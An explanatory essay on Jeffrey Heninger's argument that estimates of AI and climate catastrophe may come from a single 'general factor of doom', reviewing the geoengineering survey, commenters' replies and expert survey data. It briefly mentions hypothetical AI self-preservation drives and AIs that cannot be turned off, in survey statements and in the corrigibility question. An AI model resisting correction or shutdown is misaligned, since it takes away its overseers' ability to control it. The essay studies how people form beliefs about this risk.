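# Jeffrey Heninger's "Against a General Factor of Doom"

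## What the post argues and the climate survey it starts from

Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* is a short essay about one way people's estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence might go wrong. Heninger wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence on how advanced AI may develop and surveys machine learning researchers about it. AI Impacts published the essay on 22 November 2022, and it went up the next day on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk debate.

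People in those circles often quote a p(doom), the probability they give to AI ending in catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition. Some people mean human extinction, others include a permanent loss of control over the future, and many never give a date. Heninger also uses the term loosely, for both climate change and AI, and allows that for some people it may be more a "vague feeling of doominess" than a number.

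The essay is about where that number or feeling comes from. A person could build an overall estimate from the answers to many smaller questions. Or the overall feeling could come first and determine those answers, and Heninger calls such a feeling a general factor of doom. The name seems to come from psychology, where the "general factor" of intelligence is a single quantity that researchers infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Heninger uses "doomy" to describe an answer that makes catastrophe more likely.

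### A result that looked backwards

Heninger got the idea from a survey of climate experts about geoengineering, which here means deliberately cooling the planet. Experts who expected severe global damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering than their more hopeful colleagues. This seemed backwards to Heninger, because someone who expects a disaster and thinks the main plan is failing should, if anything, be more interested in looking into a backup.

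Heninger guesses that each expert first forms an overall view of how bad climate change looks, then answers every new question to match. He does not claim to know how the expert forms that view. It might come from thinking hard about one specific question, from temperament, or from something else. A pessimistic expert would then say that the damage will be severe, that emissions cuts won't be enough, and that geoengineering wouldn't help, but all three answers would reflect the same initial judgment.

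To check the guess, Heninger proposes asking people questions that all bear on how badly things go but have no obvious connection to each other. The climate examples are how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if aerosols in the stratosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. These are well chosen because three of the four fix the size of the shock in advance, so a person's opinion about how much warming is coming should not affect the answer. The questions then depend on meteorology, demography, American energy politics and botany, and an expert's view on one should be a poor guide to the same expert's view on the rest. If the same people still tend to give the gloomy answers, Heninger would take that as evidence that they are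 answering from a mood and not from a detailed model of the world. Heninger does not run the survey in the essay.

### Nine questions about AI

Heninger then wonders whether the same thing happens among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The essay lists nine questions that bear on the risk:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work)? People call their answers "timelines".
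2. Once AGI exists, how quickly does AI go from roughly human ability to far beyond it? This is "takeoff", and a hard or fast takeoff is a quick one.
3. How fragile are good values? If an ethical system is slightly off, is the result nearly as good, or much worse?
4. How difficult is it for people to teach an AI a set of values?
5. How difficult is it to make an AGI corrigible, that is, willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down?
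6. Will simple failures of alignment turn up before catastrophic ones?
7. If nobody solves the alignment problem, how likely is human extinction?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

These are very different kinds of question. Predicting timelines is technology forecasting, the fragility of values is close to moral philosophy, corrigibility is engineering, and enforcement is politics. The extinction question is about a conditional probability, so a person can answer "very likely" while thinking the condition will probably never apply because someone will solve alignment.

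Heninger's impression is that many people's answers correlate anyway, but the essay includes the caveat "I don't have any good evidence for this," and Heninger found none in a quick look at some existing survey data. Heninger also grants that some answers should correlate, such as those on timelines and takeoff, though people disagree about which. One person might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard" and expect agreement within each group but not between them. Another might think that steering an AI and steering human institutions are much the same problem, and so expect the alignment and governance answers to correlate. Heninger argues that with so many defensible ways to connect the questions, it would be odd for the answers to all nine to correlate, and that if they did, a general factor of doom would be the natural explanation to suspect.

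The essay compares the general factor of doom to some better-known biases. In the halo effect, one good impression of a person or brand spreads to everything else about them (the negative version is the horns effect). In mood affiliation, people react to an argument's effect on the mood around an issue instead of to the argument itself. Heninger thinks the general factor of doom is narrower and feels less emotional, because the people who might have it also have detailed arguments for why the future will go very badly or very well. Each future they describe is plausible on its own, but Heninger finds it suspicious that, out of all the plausible futures, people concentrate on a few in which nearly every question comes out the same way.

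Heninger therefore recommends answering the specific questions independently, combining the answers into several plausible pathways, and only then working out p(doom). Heninger concedes that this is harder than going by an overall feeling and would not be surprised if few people did it.

### What the climate experts actually answered

The survey that prompted the post is reported in Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (2019), published in *Nature Climate Change*. It had 723 respondents in 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering* (2019). About 70% came from the United Nations climate negotiations and 30% from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The questions date from around 2015, when countries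 were submitting their first pledges for what became the Paris Agreement.

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger used "geoengineering" mostly to mean reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere. They asked respondents how important it was to include geoengineering in the negotiations, to what extent more money should go into researching it, and whether they would favour using it on a large scale if it became too late to prevent a climate catastrophe by conventional means. To measure pessimism, they asked how climate change would affect living conditions up to 2100, both in the world and in the respondent's own country. About half of those who answered chose "very negative" for the world, and 30% did for their own country.

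They then estimated how much each belief shifted the chance that an expert supported geoengineering, holding other things equal, including the expert's age, sex, training and employer and the emissions of the expert's country. In the models that contain both the global and the home forecast, the results look like this:

| Question | Share in favour | Shift if the expert expects "very negative" effects on the world | Shift if the expert expects "very negative" effects at home |
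|---|---|---|---|
| Include it in the negotiations | 45% | 14 to 16 points lower | 6 to 11 points higher |
| Put more money into research | 53% | 17 to 19 points lower | 18 to 25 points higher |
| Use it in a climate emergency | 64% | 9 points lower | 10 to 11 points higher |

The puzzling link does appear in this sample, and it is moderate in size. It is clearest for research money and weakest for emergency use, where it falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers replaced the experts' own forecasts for their home countries with a published estimate of how much income each country stands to lose, the three global shifts shrank to about 11, 9 and 4 points. The link is statistically clear mainly among the negotiators. In the smaller IPCC group it runs in the same direction but is mostly too weak to distinguish from noise. Experts' jobs mattered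 at least as much as their pessimism, with 64% of the negotiators wanting more research money, compared with 31% of the IPCC group.

The evidence is more mixed for the other half of the puzzle, confidence in current efforts. Each step up a four-point scale of confidence in national pledges was associated with 13 to 16 points more support for research, which fits Heninger's description. But a separate measure, of how far big emitters would cut emissions without a new agreement, had no clear connection with wanting geoengineering in the negotiations.

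"Opposed" is also a strong word for what many of these people said. An expert who called geoengineering "moderately important" for the negotiations counted as unsupportive, and so did one who was "indifferent" to using it in an emergency. But when the researchers reran the analysis on the full four-point scales, the main results held.

Heninger's essay leaves out the last column of the table, which counts against the guess. Experts who expected severe damage in their own country were more favourable to geoengineering. In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recalls that the two researchers had expected, as Heninger would have, that the most worried experts would be the most open to it. The global answers surprised them, and they found the pattern they had predicted only in the home-country answers.

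Experts who are more pessimistic about the world tend to be more pessimistic about their own country, even after accounting for how exposed and how rich that country is. One would expect this with or without a general factor. But pessimism about the world goes with less support for geoengineering, while pessimism about home goes with more. A single level of gloom can't explain both relationships by itself. If it drove everything, both forecasts would be rough measures of it, and support for geoengineering would fall as it rose. Of two experts who agree about the world, the one more pessimistic about home would probably be gloomier overall, and so should support geoengineering less, but in the data that expert supports it more.

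Experts' forecasts for their own countries also tracked published estimates of income loss there, so the experts were at least partly answering the question they were asked. A general factor could still partly explain the global answers, but it can't fully explain the survey's results, and this survey is the essay's only worked example.

### Other ways to explain it

A commenter on Heninger's post, Ape in the coat, suggested that the experts simply prefer a particular remedy. On this account, people who think current efforts are inadequate usually have a policy in mind, so they see every forecast of damage as a reason to adopt it and geoengineering as a competing option. The commenter suspected something similar in AI safety, where people who hope researchers will solve the technical problem are pessimistic about regulation.

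Another reader, sanxiyn, objected that no single policy could solve climate change. By sanxiyn's figure, eliminating every coal plant would cut global emissions by at most 20%, which leaves plenty for geoengineering to do, so the two should complement each other. Ape in the coat answered that the preferred remedy can be a package of policies. Cutting emissions still competes with geoengineering, because the better geoengineering works, the less urgent the cuts become, so treating the two as competitors need not be faulty reasoning.

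Worry about competition with emissions cuts is common in later surveys. Cherry and colleagues (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, put Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's three questions, adapted to stratospheric aerosols, to 871 people who had attended recent UN climate summits. Of those who opposed using the technology in an emergency, 68% thought it would crowd out emissions cuts. In a 2025 *New Scientist* survey of 120 IPCC contributors, 68% named weaker support for emissions cuts among the most serious risks, according to SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* (2025).

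The 2019 data fit the idea less well. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger recorded how important each expert thought it was to negotiate about five conventional topics, such as emissions targets, land use and adaptation. Each step up the four-point scale went with about 30 points *more* support for including geoengineering. If geoengineering were a rival to those measures, support should have fallen. Some of the increase surely comes from people who tick "very important" for everything, but it is still hard to reconcile with a simple rivalry. Experts on the technology also don't seem to give emissions cuts lower priority. In *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour* (Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018), experts divided a climate budget, and specialists in reflecting sunlight set aside no less for emissions cuts than other climate experts did.

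A third commenter, Lao Mein, distinguished expecting a measure to fail from opposing it. The point holds for the survey, since none of the three questions asked whether geoengineering would work. This matters for Heninger's guess because expecting geoengineering to fail is pessimistic, but either an optimist or a pessimist could oppose it. The monsoon and sea-level questions therefore test the guess better.

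Lao Mein went further, in a comment self-rated as "~30% sophistry". Lao Mein suspected that climate scientists oppose geoengineering *more* the more plausible they find it, because they use the threat of catastrophe to push for changes in society, and a cheap fix would reduce the pressure for those changes. Davies (2026), a law professor, reaches a similar but milder view in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*. Of three explanations for the opposition to research, Davies finds the most plausible to be concern about the kind of society that geoengineering might create or allow to continue. The other two are fears about safety or governance, and confidence in fast emissions cuts. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, from a campaign against the technology, instead lists eight recurring reasons for opposition and presents them as serious legal, political, ethical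 and scientific concerns.

When researchers ask experts directly about solar geoengineering, the most common answer is that it is dangerous. In the survey by Cherry and colleagues, 81% of those against emergency use called it too risky. *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering*, which draws on interviews with 63 climate experts in India and the United States in 2021, reports that 3% supported using it, 35% opposed it, and the experts generally leaned towards precaution. People with the motive that Lao Mein suspects might also call it dangerous, but the risks are real. Stratospheric aerosols could damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall, and stopping their use suddenly would put ecosystems under great strain.

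A belief about physical risk could also explain both answers without involving mood. Someone who believes the climate is easily upset will expect severe damage from carbon dioxide and trouble from spraying the stratosphere. This explanation would fit the home-country result too, since people who expect the worst damage at home have more reason to accept a risky remedy. Similarly, Cherry and colleagues found that delegates from the Global South, which stands to suffer most from warming, were more supportive than those from the Global North.

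It is unclear whether the original puzzle would appear again. Cherry and colleagues did not ask delegates how much damage they expected, and only 4.4% of the people they contacted took part. Some other evidence shows the pattern Heninger thought the original survey should have shown. A third of the IPCC contributors in the *New Scientist* survey had become more supportive of research because emissions cuts were going badly. Baum (2025), in *A new hope or phantom menace*, found that worry about climate change and hope were both associated with greater public support for climate interventions.

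### Doomy in some ways, tractable in others

Heninger ends the LessWrong post with an argument that doesn't depend on the climate survey. The future of AI, climate change or public health is likely to be surprisingly bad in some respects and surprisingly manageable in others, so a single level of doom is too simple to describe it. Heninger's example is the Covid pandemic. Heninger was surprised that designing a good vaccine had taken only two days, and that public health agencies so readily followed political considerations instead of reasoning about probabilities. Heninger had been too gloomy about vaccine design and not gloomy enough about the agencies, so being more or less gloomy overall would have corrected one error and worsened the other.

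That is one person's recollection of two surprises, so it illustrates the claim more than it supports it. Climate experts do seem to hold mixed outlooks of this kind, at least as a group. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 211 IPCC authors in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. They found that 86% expected warming to pass 2°C by 2100, with a median guess of 2.7°C. Yet the respondents were fairly hopeful about emissions. Their median date for reaching net zero carbon dioxide was 2075, and they expected the world to be removing 5 billion tonnes of the gas a year by 2050.

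Heninger might take some comfort from that, though group medians cannot show whether the gloomy answers cluster in the same individuals. Wynes and colleagues also point out that reaching net zero in 2075 fits scenarios that hold warming to about 2°C, not 2.7°C. The respondents may distrust the scenarios, may have understood the questions differently, or may have answered each question sensibly on its own without checking whether the answers fit together, and the survey results cannot show which.

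## Which answers about AI risk should move together

A correlation between two answers suggests bias only if people have no good reason to give those answers together. Heninger concedes that answers to some pairs of the nine AI questions should be correlated, and much of the discussion under the LessWrong post was about how many. The dispute matters because a coherent view of how AI will develop can lead someone to the same pessimistic answers as a gloomy frame of mind.

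### Mood affiliation and suspicious convergence

Among the biases Heninger lists, mood affiliation is closest to a general factor of doom. The economist Tyler Cowen described it in *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) as choosing a mood first and then finding views to match. He wrote that in debates about economic growth, the mood is often plain optimism or pessimism, and a set of "ought-to-be-independent views" follows from it. His examples include people who notice that air and water have become cleaner and then dismiss well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems because they feel an urge to counter anything pessimistic.

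With this wording, mood affiliation is nearly the same as a general factor of doom, although Heninger considers the two distinct. The halo effect is less similar, since it starts from a single impression rather than a view of the whole future.

Heninger also mentions "suspicious convergence", an idea from Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. The best way to achieve one goal is usually not the best way to achieve another, so Oliver probably just likes opera. Heninger distinguishes this from a general factor of doom because Oliver keeps an old conclusion after the reasons for it have changed, while a general factor would link many beliefs that a person holds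 at the same time.

However, a shared mood doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. A reply to Cowen on the economics site Econlib argued that his account was incomplete because only some moods are symptoms of error. A person who works carefully through nine questions and gets nine bad answers will probably feel gloomy, so someone who sees only the gloom and the answers can't tell which came first.

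### What one common cause would look like

A simple model makes the problem more precise. Score every answer so that a higher number is doomier, and rescale the scores so that each question has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across people. Let D be a person's overall doominess, on the same scale. Then suppose that the person's answer to question j is

answer_j = a_j × D + noise_j

where a_j, the "loading", is how strongly doominess affects that question, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer. The noise on one question is independent of D and of the noise on the others. When we multiply a person's answers to questions j and k and average over everyone, the noise cancels out and leaves a_j × a_k, which is the correlation between the two questions.

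Nine questions make 36 pairs. If every loading is 0.7, the answers in each pair correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This would be a strong general factor, but doominess would account for only 49% of the variation in each answer, so many gloomy people would give hopeful answers to some questions.

Now suppose people differ on two ordinary beliefs, "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", rather than on overall doominess. Each question depends on one of these beliefs, again with a loading of 0.7. Answers to two questions that depend on different beliefs then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 × the correlation between the two beliefs.

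| What drives the answers | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| One overall level of doom | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two unrelated beliefs | 0.49 | 0 |
| Two beliefs that correlate at 0.5 | 0.49 | about 0.25 |

In the last row, every pair of answers correlates positively, even though no single factor drives them. So we can't infer from positive correlations alone whether there is one cause or two. The sizes of the correlations can help, because with two causes, answers in the same group correlate noticeably more strongly than answers in different groups.

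Even 36 equal correlations would not show what D is. It could be a mood, a considered belief about how powerful AI will become, or trust in a particular writer, if people adopt that writer's answers as a set.

Correlations between answers might not have a single cause. For example, there could be 200 independent considerations about AI, with the answer to each question depending equally on 100 of them, picked at random. Any two answers would then share about 50 considerations and correlate at about 0.5, almost exactly as they would with a strong general factor.

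This weakens Heninger's argument that correlations across all nine questions would point to a general factor, because several kinds of careful reasoning could also produce them. Finding most pairs uncorrelated would be more informative, since a strong general factor would then be hard to defend.

### Timelines and takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, sympathised with the post but objected that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) should correlate heavily. Short timelines give the world less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff gives it less time to react and correct failures, so both should raise p(doom). Kokotajlo was surprised that people's views on the three didn't correlate more.

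The link between p(doom) and the specific answers is consistent with Heninger's argument, because anyone who follows the post's advice and works out p(doom) from those answers will get a higher figure when they are worse. The link between timelines and takeoff is a harder case because both are inputs to p(doom). On that link, Heninger cites someone who seems to expect the opposite of what Kokotajlo expects.

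That person is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff will probably be slow, because someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that version would already transform the world. "Slow" here means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Slow takeoff in this sense should make AGI arrive sooner. If AI becomes useful gradually, weaker systems can speed up the research that leads to stronger ones. Researchers would have to reach AGI without that help if AI were of little use until the last step. In a later debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, Christiano described a possible path in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, then perhaps doubles it again six months later, and again three months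 after that.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about the word "sooner". Yudkowsky called it disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. Those effects come earlier only relative to when superintelligence is within reach, and that date depends on how hard one thinks the problem is.

In his comments, Kokotajlo combined the two claims. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a slow takeoff shortens timelines by speeding up research. But difficulty varies, and the harder AGI is to build, the later it arrives and the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo thought the second effect was larger.

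An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. Takeoff is fast in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, and AGI takes this long to arrive:

| | With fast takeoff | With slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 6 years | 5 years |
| AGI is hard | 21 years | 20 years |
| Average | 9 years | 17 years |

In each of the first two rows, slow takeoff brings AGI a year sooner, as Christiano's argument implies. But most fast takeoffs happen in the easy world and most slow ones in the hard world, so the average time to AGI is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 21 = 9 years with a fast takeoff and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 years with a slow one. Someone who learned only that takeoff would be fast should therefore expect AGI earlier.

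This example concerns the possibilities one forecaster considers, while Heninger asks about differences between people. The pattern across people depends on what they disagree about. If they mainly disagree about how hard AGI is to build, those who think it is easy will give short timelines and predict a fast takeoff, so the two doomy answers will be correlated. If they all agree that it is hard and disagree only about takeoff, those who expect a fast one should give slightly *longer* timelines.

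More detailed models contain both effects. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could automate all of them. If full automation is easier, the gap between those two points can be smaller, so easy AGI means a fast takeoff. But when Davidson held the difficulty of AGI constant, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years.

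The definition of takeoff matters here too, because Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Heninger's begins. The weaker AI that speeds up research arrives before AGI, so it can make AGI arrive sooner. Takeoff in Heninger's list covers only what happens after AGI, so it can't affect when AGI arrives. Under that definition, Christiano's argument applies only if slow progress after AGI is a sign of gradual progress before it.

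The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, also links short timelines to fast takeoff. AI's ability to speed up research grows at least as fast as in the group's previous model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027. The modellers partly built this link in, so the result is not independent evidence for it. They assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at choosing research directions, and some of the model's other parameters make automation more powerful both before and after AI becomes a superhuman coder.

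Kokotajlo has also become less sure that short timelines and fast takeoff are positively correlated. He asserted this in 2022, but in the 2025 update he said, "I'm not sure that's correct". If AGI takes a long time, vast amounts of computing power will be available by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast once someone finds a method that works.

Christiano's own views fit the positive link between short timelines and fast takeoff better than Heninger suggests. Kokotajlo recalled him saying that if AGI came by 2030, takeoff would probably be very fast. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that if AI utterly transformed the world by 2025, some important assumptions behind the slow-takeoff forecast would have failed. A thoughtful group of people might well produce a moderate correlation between timelines and takeoff, so we can learn very little from it about a general factor of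 doom.

### How far one belief can reach

Some beliefs about AI affect many answers at once. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of takeoff speed. Cotra measures takeoff by how quickly physical technology improves once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to develop AGI could probably impose its will on the rest. A misaligned AI that could easily design a plague and then survive without people could cause human extinction. Slowing AI down would also be more valuable if takeoff is fast, because the world would have time to absorb one enormous change before the next. Someone who expects no real takeoff would reject all three conclusions, and neither side's answers would have to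 come from a general mood about AI.

Cotra also says that even people who are fairly relaxed about existential risk now often expect AGI within ten years, but think it will transform the world slowly. A strong general factor should make this combination of low concern and short timelines uncommon. Cotra's observation is an impression, not a survey result, and the pattern may partly come from definitions, since Cotra thinks people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to have a milder kind of "AGI" in mind.

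In the discussion of Heninger's post, Richard Korzekwa asked how much a single belief of this kind could explain. Korzekwa's candidate was the view that current lines of research lead to AGI by default and with little warning. People who believe this have a reason to be pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first attempt, and the chances of coordinating in time. But Korzekwa did not see how it would lead to four other beliefs that often accompany these:

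1. Warning shots (smaller AI disasters that reveal the danger) won't improve anyone's behaviour at all. This is a stronger claim than that the response will be too small.
2. Someone, somewhere, will almost certainly put large resources into building AGI, even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
3. Narrow AI, which can do only particular kinds of task, basically doesn't matter strategically.
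4. The cost of computing power will almost certainly keep falling at close to its past rate.

According to Korzekwa, people hold these beliefs in a way that the first group doesn't explain. They think institutions are incapable of coordinating, not only that AGI will come too suddenly for them to do so. They dismiss narrow AI because they think nothing short of superintelligence can really steer the world, not just because there will be too little time for narrow AI to matter. Korzekwa allowed that part of the list could be explained by a second belief, that it is hard to align anything, including institutions and civilisations. Korzekwa gave some credence to both beliefs but still found the overall case for strong correlations "iffy".

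This is a good reply, and the item on computing costs is especially useful. Cheaper computing is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it has no obvious connection to whether governments would learn from a disaster. If people who are confident that computing will get cheaper also tend to be pessimistic about governments learning, neither a belief that AGI will arrive suddenly nor a belief that institutions are hard to steer would explain it.

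Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 debate shows how hard it is to judge this from the arguments alone. He expected governments to respond to alarming AI about as well as they had responded to Covid, and he expected that if one group of developers backed off, another would go ahead. He also thought bureaucracy would limit the effects of narrow AI, since people could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Heninger drew a more mixed lesson from nearly the same facts about vaccines. Yudkowsky had a separate argument for each conclusion, but Heninger guesses that people with a general factor of doom will have such arguments.

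Kokotajlo replied that he might quibble over details but basically agreed with Korzekwa that, in theory, the four beliefs should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff. He also wanted someone to test how strongly they correlate in practice, to find out how much of a general doom bias people have. Heninger and his main critic were now quite close. They agreed that some answers should go together, that some shouldn't, and that they needed data on the rest.

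### One person's nine answers

Another commenter, leogao, defended the correlations more broadly, arguing that answers to most of the nine questions should correlate because the questions are mostly about one underlying model, approached from different directions. Leogao said that many combinations of answers may not be coherent, and that a community good at finding the truth should converge on most questions, leaving only a few cruxes.

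The point about cruxes is right if the crux bears on the other questions. When people agree on everything except such a crux, it will drive any differences in their other answers, and those answers will correlate strongly. Disagreement about takeoff could affect many of the nine questions, but disagreement about how to design good governance probably wouldn't.

Heninger suggested examining the claim about coherence through a short story. The writer would choose "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each of the nine questions, then try to write a plausible future that fits the answers. If writers could do this for most of the 512 possible combinations, coherence would be a poor explanation for why people favour the few in which nearly all the answers are the same.

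Leogao then answered all nine questions, and six of the answers are doomy. Leogao leaned towards short timelines, mostly assumed a fast takeoff, and expected values to be fragile, corrigibility to be hard, and governance to be hard to implement and enforce. Leogao also put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment, a condition that excludes cases where alignment turns out to be easy. The other three answers lean the other way. Leogao did not expect teaching an AGI a set of values to be hard (question 4), thought simple alignment failures would come before catastrophic ones and arguably already had (question 6), and considered a good governance mechanism relatively easy to design, leaving aside whether anyone could implement it (question 8).

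None of the three hopeful answers makes leogao much more hopeful overall. Leogao thought that teaching values was irrelevant to how things might go wrong, that simple failures wouldn't change enough minds, and that there was little point in separating the design of governance from its enforcement. Leogao also thought that even a slower takeoff wouldn't help much, because the world would still be unlikely to respond adequately. What leogao wrote is consistent with a model in which the real danger lies elsewhere. It is also consistent with reaching the same conclusion whatever the answer is, a bit like Oliver and the opera.

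One person's answers can't establish a correlation between two questions, because a correlation means that people who are gloomier than average on one also tend to be gloomier than average on the other. Even a community of pessimists might show no correlation. Suppose that 90% of people give the doomy answer to each of the nine questions, and that each person's answers are independent of one another. About 39% of people would still give the doomy answer to all nine, because 0.9 to the ninth power is about 0.39. Anyone who met them might suspect a general factor of doom, even though the correlations would be zero.

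Leogao's three hopeful answers are also consistent with a general factor. In the one-factor model with loadings of 0.7 and normally distributed noise, a person whose overall doominess is one standard deviation above average would typically give one or two answers out of nine that were more hopeful than average. About one such person in six would give three or more.

### Questions that could separate the explanations

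A better test would use pairs of questions whose answers should correlate in one direction if people answer from a detailed model and in the other if they answer from a mood. For example, a survey could tell people to assume that training AGI takes a particular amount of computing power, then ask when AGI will arrive and how long takeoff, as Davidson defines it, will last. Christiano's argument implies that, with the computing requirement fixed, people who expect a faster takeoff should give later dates for AGI, whereas people answering from an overall sense of doom would pair a faster takeoff with earlier dates.

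The survey would also have to hold other things constant, such as how much companies will spend, because heavy spending could both bring AGI forward and speed up takeoff. Answers from people who had never thought about how takeoff affects timelines would be hard to interpret, since they would have no detailed model behind their answers.

The other approach is to ask about things that no shared model of AI covers. Korzekwa's items on computing costs and warning shots are one such pair. Heninger also suggests checking whether people who are doomy about one field are doomy about others. The physical questions in the climate list are the most useful for this. A belief that institutions are hard to steer could make someone pessimistic about both AI governance and American emissions, but it has no bearing on how much the Asian monsoon weakens with 1°C of warming. The survey should also include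 some questions where the doomy answer is a low number and others where it is a high one. Otherwise, people who simply favour large numbers would seem to have a general factor of doom.

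## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Heninger had two pieces of data to look at in 2022, and neither was much help. One was AI Impacts' own survey of machine learning researchers from that year. Heninger picked three pairs of questions from it at random and compared the answers. They concern HLAI, or human-level AI, which is roughly what this discussion has called AGI:

1. How likely is technological progress to be ten times faster two years after HLAI arrives? And in what year does the chance of HLAI reach 50%?
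2. How likely is AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of HLAI? And how likely is HLAI within 20 years?
3. How likely are humans to go extinct because they lose control of HLAI? And how likely is HLAI within 10 years?

None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger couldn't tell whether the researchers had several detailed models or "don't even have a simple model", and thought the survey was probably weak evidence about people who work on AI safety.

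Every pair includes a question about timelines, which makes the check weaker than it looks. In the one-factor model, all three correlations will be near zero if general doominess barely affects people's timelines, even if it strongly affects everything else. The first two pairs also compare timelines with takeoff, and there are sensible reasons to expect a correlation in either direction. In the extinction pair, however, both a gloomy mood and Kokotajlo's point about preparation time should make people who expect HLAI soon more worried about extinction. If there really is no correlation, many respondents probably didn't connect the two questions.

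The other piece of data was an informal graph by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. It covers two questions about doom and comes with a warning that it is "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors". Heninger saw some correlation between answers to the two questions and noticed that people bunched at the extremes, as if most had a p(doom) close to 0 or 1. Heninger would not consider this strong evidence even if the graph were accurate, and wanted data on more than two questions.

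Two questions can't test the one-factor model, because they yield one correlation and the model has two loadings to adjust, so some pair of loadings will always fit. Three questions yield three correlations for three loadings, and the model usually still fits. With four questions it can fail. If r₁₂ is the correlation between questions 1 and 2, and so on, a single factor requires

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

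In the earlier example, two beliefs correlate at 0.5, questions 1 and 2 depend on one belief, and questions 3 and 4 depend on the other. The left side is then 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, and the right side is 0.245 × 0.245, or about 0.06. A survey with enough questions and people could detect a difference of that size.

### Two views of AI among experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

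| Statement, shortened | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| 3. Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
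| 5. People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| 9. Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree with statements 4, 5 and 6, while people who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to agree with 7 and 9. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant at the 5% level. That is a low bar, because a correlation of 0.25 means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

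The two clusters could reflect one general factor rather than two separate ones. Someone who rejects the "tool" statements will probably accept the "agent" ones, so the clusters could be opposite ends of a single scale from relaxed to worried.

But many of these answers should correlate anyway. Statements 5 and 9 are close to opposites, and so are 4 and 7. An AI with a drive for self-preservation would also be harder to turn off, which connects 7 to 6. Heninger's test needs questions that have little to do with each other, but Field took these from common objections to AI safety, which naturally overlap.

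Field also describes a strong correlation between risk beliefs and "timelines", but the question was when we *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who said "never" gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.8, and people who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4. This is unsurprising, because someone who thinks a machine is hard to turn off has a reason not to want it built. The doomy forecast is that AGI will arrive soon, but worried people usually want it to arrive late or not at all, so this question can't substitute for the timelines question on Heninger's list.

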